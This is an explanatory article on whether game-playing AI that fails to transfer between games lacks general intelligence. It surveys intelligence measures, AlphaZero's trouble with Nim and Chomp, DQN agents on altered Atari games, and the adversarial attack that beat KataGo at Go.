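# Whether success on one game and failure to transfer to another shows a lack of general intelligence

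## What counts as general intelligence when the evidence is a game

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the ability to learn and do well at a wide range of tasks, including ones that neither the system nor its makers prepared for. Researchers have looked for it in games for more than half a century, partly because games have fixed rules and a score, and partly because people who play well seem clever. Programs now beat the best human players at chess and Go, but many of those programs cannot play anything else. Whether that shows a lack of general intelligence depends on the case and on what one means by the term.

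In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported two results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models. The model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a long role-playing video game, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. At the time, there was no agreed way to interpret that failure. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a newer model scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

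### The basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts on, which here is usually the game. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins and the payout rule are the environment, and the money is the reward, a signal of how well the agent is doing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

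Reinforcement learning is a way of training machines in which the system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. In self-play, the system plays against a copy of itself, so the number of practice games is limited mainly by the available computing power.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of it, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. It cannot press a button on its own, so it plays through a harness, the software that feeds it the game, carries out its moves and may add memory, tools or hints. A task-specific harness contains its human author's knowledge of the game, such as a map. ARC Prize tests models in two more general harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter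 harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Transfer means doing better at a new task because of what one learned on an earlier one. A chess player who picks up draughts faster than a complete beginner shows transfer, even if she loses all her early games. Narrow competence is skill that holds on the tasks a system's makers trained or built it for and drops sharply on others. The clearest check for it is an unseen game, one that neither the system nor its developers had encountered before the test. Developers often respond to a failure with a patch, a change that removes that particular failure through extra training, code or instructions.

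### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess demands of people: search, perception, memory, planning, and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, disproving the natural assumption that a machine would need all of these to beat the world champion. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), its builders had learned how to make a chess program but very little about human thought, and neither the program nor the know-how carried over to anything but similar board games.

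Chollet argues that people confuse skill, which is how well a system does at a task, with the ability to acquire skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it and could probably have learned many other things. A program that plays well may lack that ability, because its makers can give it skill by writing in their own knowledge or by supplying practically unlimited practice. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a suitable action, and responds to every new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. With enough data, the table plays that game well, but the added data doesn't make it any better at learning another game.

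An old complaint against this line of argument comes from the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that each time a machine did something clever, critics announced that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the complaint credits the program with the engineers' intelligence. That seems right about Deep Blue, but it is less obviously right about a system that learned several games from scratch, without anyone programming in knowledge of each one, since much of the learning then took place in the machine.

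Chollet distinguishes a learner from the "skill program" it produces. A training algorithm for games may be an intelligent system, while the finished network for one game is only its product. So if a trained Go network cannot play chess, that is a failure of the network, and the algorithm that produced it might still do well if someone ran it again on chess.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any agent at all, human or not. They boiled the existing definitions down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the phrase into a sum:

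Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V is the total reward it can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a random string of that length has no short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The justification is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People apply it when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58.

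To keep the sum short, suppose only two environments exist. Game A needs a 10-bit program and game B a 4-bit one, though real games need far more. A specialist has an expected reward of 0.95 at A and 0 at B, while a dabbler has 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B.

- Specialist: 0.95/1024 + 0/16 ≈ 0.0009
- Dabbler: 0.2/1024 + 0.6/16 ≈ 0.0377

The dabbler scores about forty times higher than the specialist. Swapping the program lengths, so that A is the simple game, gives the specialist 0.0594 and the dabbler 0.0131, which reverses the ranking. The ranking depends on how simple the failed game is, because failing at an elaborate game barely lowers the score.

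By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has little weight in the sum and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. It would score below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions tend to bring reward. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. They also allow that a human might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for handling the senses.

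No one can calculate Υ for a real system, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter treat this dependence as minor because switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but in the example only six bits separate A from B.

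*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as the basis for the measure. Someone who thinks complicated games matter as much as simple ones has no reason to accept either ranking.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's definition discounts whatever a system's makers put in. Intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In outline, each task contributes

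skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, with a weight for how much the assessor values each. The full formula also averages over possible courses of training. It includes only those that bring the system up to the required skill, so a task at which the system always fails contributes zero.

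Three of these quantities are ratios of program lengths, measured against the shortest program that plays the game well enough in the test. Priors are the share of that program that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant information the system receives during practice, as a fraction of the same program's length, counting only what is new to the system at each step. If a quick learner has absorbed everything useful after ten steps, the next ninety add nothing to its experience, while a slow learner that needs all hundred steps keeps gaining experience throughout.

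Generalization difficulty is the share of the program for the test that someone would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that does best in training. A value of 0 means the test requires nothing beyond the training program, and a value near 1 means that program helps very little.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, with priors of 0.1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.4. The first needs experience of 0.5 and the second needs 1.1 (experience can exceed 1 when a slow learner needs the same information more than once). Dividing generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives about 0.67 (0.4/0.6) for the first system and 0.33 (0.4/1.2) for the second. On this task, the first therefore counts as twice as intelligent as the second, even though they play equally well.

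The same device measures how difficult it is to get from game A to game B. It divides the length of the shortest program that turns a good player of A into a good player of B by the length of the shortest program that plays B well. If good play at B takes 1,000 bits and a player of A is missing only 100 of them, the difficulty is 0.1; if it is missing 900, the difficulty is 0.9. Failing at B looks much worse in the first case. The basic formula doesn't account for transfer between tasks because Chollet, for simplicity, returns the system to its starting state before each new one. He notes that the definitions can be extended to systems that keep learning from task to task.

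He also grades generalization in words:

- *Local* generalization copes with new instances of a known task, as when an image classifier recognises cats in photographs it has not seen.
- *Broad* generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the makers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
- *Extreme* generalization handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier.

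OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Chollet treats its skill as local generalization, the ability to handle new situations within a familiar task.

At any grade of generalization, a situation may be new to the system but familiar to its developers, who have prepared the system for it. Developer-aware generalization requires the situation to be new to both. The formula accounts for this by treating the system's initial state, including everything its developers built in, as already given.

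On this account, people are general only within limits. They do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when they are asked for the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest. This is a fairly exact human counterpart to failing at a small variation of a game.

Under this definition, a system that could already do everything in the test would score poorly because it had nothing to adapt to, a result some readers will find perverse. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet offers the definition as a useful one and does not claim it is the only one. The program lengths in his formula, like Legg and Hutter's K, cannot be computed, so in practice the formula serves as a list of things to find out: what the makers built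 in, how much practice the system had, and how much the test differs from that practice.

### Profiles of human abilities

A more practical approach is to measure how much of the range of human abilities a system covers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological theory of human abilities, to divide 100 points equally among ten areas, from general knowledge and mathematics to working memory and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57. The scores by area are more informative than the total, since GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

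Chess and Pokémon are not on the list, but an unfamiliar puzzle game draws on several abilities that are, including planning, inferring unstated rules from feedback, and remembering what one learned an hour ago. On this approach, failing a game is a sign that some ability is missing, and the useful next step is to find out which. In any long game, a score of zero for memory storage would be a plausible explanation.

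*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the approach requires parity across the whole profile, so the systems of 2025 fail it no matter how well they perform in their strongest areas. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performance under prompting is enough. This omission matters a good deal for games because it leaves open how much help from a harness is fair.

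Chollet would object to including reading and writing in the list. They are skills built up through experience, and he argues that tests of generality should exclude such skills and measure the ability to acquire new ones.

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, separate performance from generality. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" general system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as virtuoso but narrow. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that these levels make generality a yes-or-no matter, and they propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks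 a system has mastered and how varied they are. A system that plays thirty games and fails at the thirty-first would get some credit on their scale.

In the table of levels that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts from Morris and colleagues, the tasks of a general system include learning new skills, so this measure of breadth includes part of Chollet's criterion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, argues that existing efforts still miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

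### Evenness up to a given difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, think that "general intelligence" mixes up two things, how far an agent can get and how evenly it gets there. Their agent is fully general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. Write ψ(h) for its success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Then:

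- Capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ(h).
- Spread S is √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the area under h × ψ(h).
- Generality is 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three agents each have a capability of 5. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, so M is 12.5, its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty and has a spread of 5. The third fails every task below difficulty 5 and solves every task above it, which gives a spread of about 7.1, the largest possible. On the normalised scale, which runs from −1 to +1, the agents score +1, 0 and −1, though all three would have the same average result on tasks spread evenly across the difficulty range.

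The measure detects real specialists. In a test with letter series, two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but lower on generality than most of the 48 human participants, because they solved some hard series based on such progressions but missed easy ones based on other patterns.

The results depend on the measure of difficulty. For 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was −0.32 with one measure and 0.11 with another. The experiments also deal with skills the systems already had. On 45 Atari video games, a group made up almost entirely of AI systems had a mean normalised generality above 0.8, but this doesn't show whether any of them could have learned another game. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say one could also apply their measure of generality to learning, but they leave that for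 later work.

### One specialist, four verdicts

Now take a system that is superb at game A and hopeless at game B, and vary only what B is like.

| Criterion | B is simpler and easier than A | B is more complex and harder than A |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Low, since B carries most of the weight | Higher than that of a system mediocre at both |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Credit for A if learning it took little; none for B | The same |
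| Human ability profiles and levels | Narrow, however well it plays A | Narrow |
| Evenness up to a given difficulty | As low as possible | Full generality, at limited capability |

The last row assumes that the levels of the two games do not overlap in difficulty. Legg and Hutter also point out that a complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Failing a game whose complexity and difficulty don't match could count heavily against an agent's general intelligence under one criterion and very little under another.

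Measures of intelligence differ in how much they depend on the way a system learned. If one system learns game A in an afternoon and another reaches the same strength only after thousands of years of simulated play, the first scores much higher on Chollet's measure. On Legg and Hutter's, their scores differ only by the reward each missed while learning, and a profile of finished abilities is the same for both. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a system, including its failure at game B, and still disagree about whether it has any general intelligence.

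## Chess, Go and Atari programs outside the game they were trained on

Deep Blue could beat Kasparov without general intelligence because its makers had built it for chess alone. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function that scores each position by how good it is. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, together with minimax, the rule for combining the scores. If move A allows replies worth +3 and −5 to the program, and move B allows replies worth +1 and 0, minimax picks B, because a sensible opponent would answer A with the −5 reply and B with the 0.

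Deep Blue's chess knowledge was in its evaluation function, which IBM's engineers and their grandmaster advisers wrote by hand. They decided, for example, what counted as a weakness around the king and how much it mattered. The search function would work for any similar two-player game, but the evaluation function would be useless for a game without kings. Deep Blue had no way to learn another game, so its inability to play one tells us little about machines that do learn.

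Programmers found it much harder to write down what makes a Go position good. According to Plaat, Go programs stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought grandmaster strength was at least a decade away. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. It used neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

### How AlphaZero learns

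DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly on records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero starts with nothing but the rules and learns from self-play. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, rebuilt the method for their own experiments and describe how it works. A neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a *prior* for each legal move, a probability that expresses how promising the move looks. The other is a *value* between −1 and 1, an estimate of how the game will end for the player to move. The program improves on these first guesses by searching, and then trains the network on the results:

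1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of play. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits.
2. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the averages of all the moves that led there.
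3. After a fixed number of these simulations, the program plays a move. Early in a training game it picks at random in proportion to the number of visits, and later it takes the most visited move.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
5. Training adjusts the network's priors towards the share of visits that each move received, and its values towards the actual result, which is +1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's.
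6. The program starts new games with the adjusted network.

The bonus is U = c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives a move a prior of 10%, but the search keeps finding good positions after it and makes 60% of its visits to that move. Training then raises the prior towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better estimate.

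The loop can also get stuck, because the search may never examine a good move to which the network gives a very low prior, and training then provides no evidence that the move is good. For example, with c = 1 and 10,000 simulations done, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.01, which is small compared with average values that range from −1 to 1.

### A general method and its narrow players

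DeepMind used the AlphaZero method to achieve superhuman play in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, training a separate network from scratch for each game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaZero among the systems that reuse the algorithm and its settings but train a new agent for every game. The sentence "AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go" is therefore true of the method but not of any single trained player, each of which mastered only one game.

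A trained Go network cannot make a chess move, because its outputs correspond only to the 361 points of a Go board and the option to pass. Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skill program it produces therefore matters for nearly every result on chess, Go and Atari.

Later methods could learn a wider range of games, but each trained program still played only the game it was trained on. AlphaZero needs the rules to work out what position follows each move. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2020, instead learns a model of the game to use in its searches, which let the same method handle Atari video games as well as chess, shogi and Go. Student of Games, from 2023, added reasoning about hidden information, so that one method could learn poker as well as chess and Go. DreamerV3 is broader still. It uses a single training configuration for more than 150 tasks, but learns a separate model and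 policy (its rule for choosing actions) for each of them.

### A children's game that self-play did not learn

By this point DeepMind seemed to have a way to tackle any game, according to Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026). People had already found exploitable weaknesses in strong Go programs, but those programs had learned Go. Zhou and Riis studied a game that the training method itself handles badly. They first circulated the study in 2022, and Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) announced its publication in the journal *Machine Learning* in March 2026.

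In Nim, two players take turns removing as many matches as they like from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last match wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. The player to move writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the ones in each column. If any count is odd, that player can win by making them all even; otherwise, that player loses against correct play.

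Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd. Taking two matches from the heap of 3 removes the 1 in that column and leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with every column even. The opponent has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make every column even again by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns. This is always a legal move because it makes the heap smaller. An empty board has only even columns, and the opponent always leaves an odd one, so the first player takes the last match.

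Neural networks have trouble learning from examples whether a number is odd or even, which is called its parity. Training works by rewarding partial clues. Someone who sees three quarters of a chessboard usually has some idea of who is ahead, so a network that has learned a few useful features of chess positions already does better than chance and can build on them. Parity has no partial clues. In a game where each of a hundred places holds either one match or none, and the player to move wins if the number of matches is odd, someone who knows what is in ninety-nine of the places still has only a 50% chance of guessing the winner.

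Self-play makes this worse. Early in training the players are weak, and when one loses from a winning position, the program labels that position as lost. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced parity learning to guessing, even for strings of moderate length.

The researchers trained separate networks for Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 matches. The six-heap game adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game also adds one of 13. Nim has a known solution, so the researchers could check the networks against it.

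| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions where the network picked the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The priors also got worse. With seven heaps, the network's top-ranked move was the best one barely more often than a random move would have been. That game has three winning opening moves, and the search failed to settle on any of them after more than four million simulations.

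Even the five-heap network made strange mistakes. On the opening position, it gave a prior of 97.9% to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap, but the network gave a prior of 97.4% to taking 8. It correctly valued the position after taking 8 at −0.99, close to a certain loss, but the search still didn't find the winning move. The percentages that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search visited that move only about nine times in 4.2 million simulations, which suggests that the network also misjudged the position after the winning move.

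Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible results from the standard starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion may win by steering every game into positions it knows. The five-heap network seems to be becoming a champion without becoming an expert. In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis similarly says of the wider result that programs trained by self-play can become competitive at Nim while missing the best move in many positions.

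#### Is the network at fault, or the training?

Zhou and Riis tested their diagnosis with two control experiments on the five-heap game. In one, they kept the training loop but replaced the network with a table that had a separate entry for every position. The table reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the network. It was no better than the network at judging who was winning, so this control supports their diagnosis only for the choice of moves.

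In the other version, each player owned certain heaps and could take matches only from those. The best strategy is to take one match at a time, so that one's own supply lasts as long as possible. The network learned this within ten rounds of training, which is good evidence that the software works. But this strategy is so simple that the comparison can't show that parity is the only obstacle in ordinary Nim.

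The study has other limits, several of which Zhou and Riis acknowledge. They used one fairly small network that reads the heaps in order, although the order is irrelevant in Nim. They did not try newer versions of AlphaZero, and they do not claim to have proved that the method can never master the game. A different input may help. In *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, a network that receives only the current position stays near chance, while one that also receives the previous position can learn a local rule for repairing whatever the last move disturbed.

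That remedy did not carry over to a related game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested it on Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square of a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. They compared the programs' moves with those of a perfect solver:

| Board | Standard AlphaZero | With recent positions added | With the solver's moves as extra training |
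|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |

In sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, by contrast, the standard program found a winning move whenever one existed. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then copying the opponent's moves along the two remaining arms. An extra column breaks the symmetry that this simple strategy needs. The difference in results shows how much the method's success can depend on whether a game has a simple solution. It isn't a failure to transfer, because the program was trained separately on each board.

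The results with the solver's help complicate Zhou and Riis's explanation. If a network of the same design can play the 10 × 11 game perfectly from the opening position when given better training signals, then self-play is failing to supply those signals, at least in Chomp. Kong and colleagues call this a plausible bottleneck. But the same 10 × 11 program matched the solver on only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves, so even with the solver's help it did not learn to play correctly from every position.

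Some chess positions also depend on parity. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, on a position built to imitate a small game of Nim. Its network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but the search corrected the mistake almost at once. But in a position from a real game, the program missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining over a million positions. In chess, search usually corrects the network's errors, which may partly explain why the method looked more universal than it was.

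Unlike a Go network that cannot play chess, the Nim programs failed at the game they had trained on, so their failure is evidence against the method, or at least against the method combined with the networks that researchers have tried. Most people who play Nim without instruction probably never discover Bouton's rule either, so the failure should not make the programs look worse than people. A clearer difference is that a person who has had the rule explained can play with any number of heaps. Zhou and Riis's five-heap network has 25 outputs, one for each possible move, and no output for taking a match from a sixth heap.

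### Atari and the deep Q-network

Atari games provided an even clearer example of a general method. In 2013 DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. For each joystick action, the network estimates the total reward that will follow, with later reward counting for less. After each action, training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen. If hitting a brick earns 1 point, the best next action has an estimated value of 10, and the discount is 0.99, the new target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Nothing in this procedure is specific to any one game.

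One network design learned dozens of games this way, but it was trained separately on each. Later algorithms reached superhuman scores on all the games in the standard Atari collection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that DQN's creators had spoken of agents that generalise past experience to new situations. Researchers rarely checked whether agents could do this, because they trained and tested them on the same game.

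One way to test transfer is to change the game slightly after training. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained a standard deep reinforcement learning agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then altered the layout, for example by raising the paddle or placing a wall in the middle, and the agent did badly without further training. Their own system, which learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, did much better. However, it received the screen already divided into objects, whereas a network learning from pixels has to learn to identify them.

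In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tested DQN agents on the alternative modes and difficulty settings built into Atari games. An agent trained on one setting often did poorly on another, even when a person would regard both as the same game. Standard techniques for discouraging a network from memorising its training data improved performance on new settings somewhat, and networks trained with them also learned those settings faster. Luo and colleagues conclude from these experiments that researchers need to distinguish between testing an agent without further training and letting it practise on the new version first.

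Such a drop is hard to interpret when the new version is harder, since people would lose points too. Blüml and colleagues therefore built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 games. Most of the variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. They lacked the original source code, so they made the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game was running.

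| Game | Normal version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent's paddle follows the ball | The opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the player |
| Freeway | A chicken crosses a busy road | The cars have stopped |
| Kangaroo | A mother kangaroo climbs to her joey past monkeys and falling coconuts | The monkeys and coconuts are gone |
| Frostbite | The player jumps between moving ice blocks | The blocks are lined up and stationary |
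| Space Invaders | Shields protect the player from fire | The shields are one or three pixels further right |

The clearest example of failure is Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use this guide to position their own paddle. When the opponent stops moving, the ball is still on the screen and no harder to return, but the agent loses its cue. Its high score in the ordinary game had not revealed this reliance on the opponent's paddle.

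To compare agents with people, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online and assigned each to one of 15 games. The participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, were tested on it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

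People's scores rose sharply on 11 of the 15 games and clearly on two more. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents got worse on most of the games. The most robust of the standard agents used the IMPALA algorithm, and even its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15. Agents that received the screen as a list of objects were unaffected by changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their scores. The best of these agents built decision trees and kept its losses below 30% on nine games.

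The study's design favours the human players in two ways. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games because most agents did worse on the altered versions and they expected that people would not. Participants also had 15 minutes to get used to the new version, while the agents could not learn during the test. In addition, the measure compares each player only with its own earlier score, so it does not show which players scored higher. Over a broader set of about 30 variations on 17 games, IMPALA's average score dropped considerably but stayed above that of expert human players.

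The selection of games affects the measured gap between the agents and people, but it matters less for the claim that agents are fragile, because every algorithm's performance also dropped considerably on the broader set. In a footnote, the paper limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplified versions of certain tasks, which is a much narrower claim than its title makes.

### Whether the method should answer for its players

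Someone who thinks DQN or AlphaZero is a step towards general intelligence can accept nearly all of these results. DQN was trained to score points in one version of Pong, where following the opponent's paddle works well, and its training never included a case where that habit hurts its play. The fair test of the method is whether it can learn the altered game when trained on it, and there is little reason to doubt that it could learn to cross a road with no moving traffic. A person's brain keeps learning throughout life, so it should be compared with the training method rather than with the frozen network that the method produces.

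Blüml and colleagues partly agree with this. They distinguish between developing a versatile algorithm and producing trained agents that can handle variations on their tasks, and they investigate only the latter. On that reading, the results on altered Atari games are evidence that the trained players have narrow competence, but they provide very little evidence about the training method. The results on Nim and Chomp are evidence about the method, because it was applied to those games directly and still fell short.

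If we accept this defence, and every change to a game requires new training, then the amount of training becomes part of how we assess the method. A program that needed another 39 days of play to handle a road on which the cars have stopped would be learning very slowly. A method could therefore always succeed in the end and still score low on skill-acquisition efficiency.

If agents fail to transfer because their training never required it, as the defence holds, then training one agent on many games should help. Luo and colleagues collect several attempts, and the results are mixed. One study of continued training across 120 configurations found that a greater variety of game worlds improved transfer to related worlds but did little for distant ones. Skill with the controls carried over most widely, and knowledge of how a particular world works carried over less. In another study, researchers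 trained a small model on two or three browser games and tested it on two unseen ones. It completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the alternatives. Every system failed every attempt at the second task, but that task needed more steps than the test allowed.

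## Go programs after one known weakness was repaired

More training can also repair a weakness within a single game. The best-documented example is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In 2022 researchers found a way to beat it. Its developer retrained it on the kind of position they had used to win, and the researchers then tried to beat it again.

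### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network, the attacker, against a frozen copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not look at its weights. A network that starts with random play almost always loses to a strong opponent, so the attacker first played an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions that searched more.

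The first attacker won through a quirk of the scoring. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the strict rules that computers use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule by hand that KataGo may pass only when passing can't change the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the patched program, which found a weakness in how KataGo plays.

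In Go, players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker makes a small group and lets the Go program KataGo surround it with a large ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points beside it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring in one move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

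Search did not save it. KataGo's strength depends on the number of visits, or simulations, that it makes before each move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

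The attacker is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Overall strength can't explain these results, so the attacker must have been exploiting something specific to KataGo.

A person can use the same plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other top Go programs in the same way, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

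### The repair and the first retest

To repair the weakness, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker, which had prompted the repair, won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits, and fewer than 6% of games when KataGo did not search.

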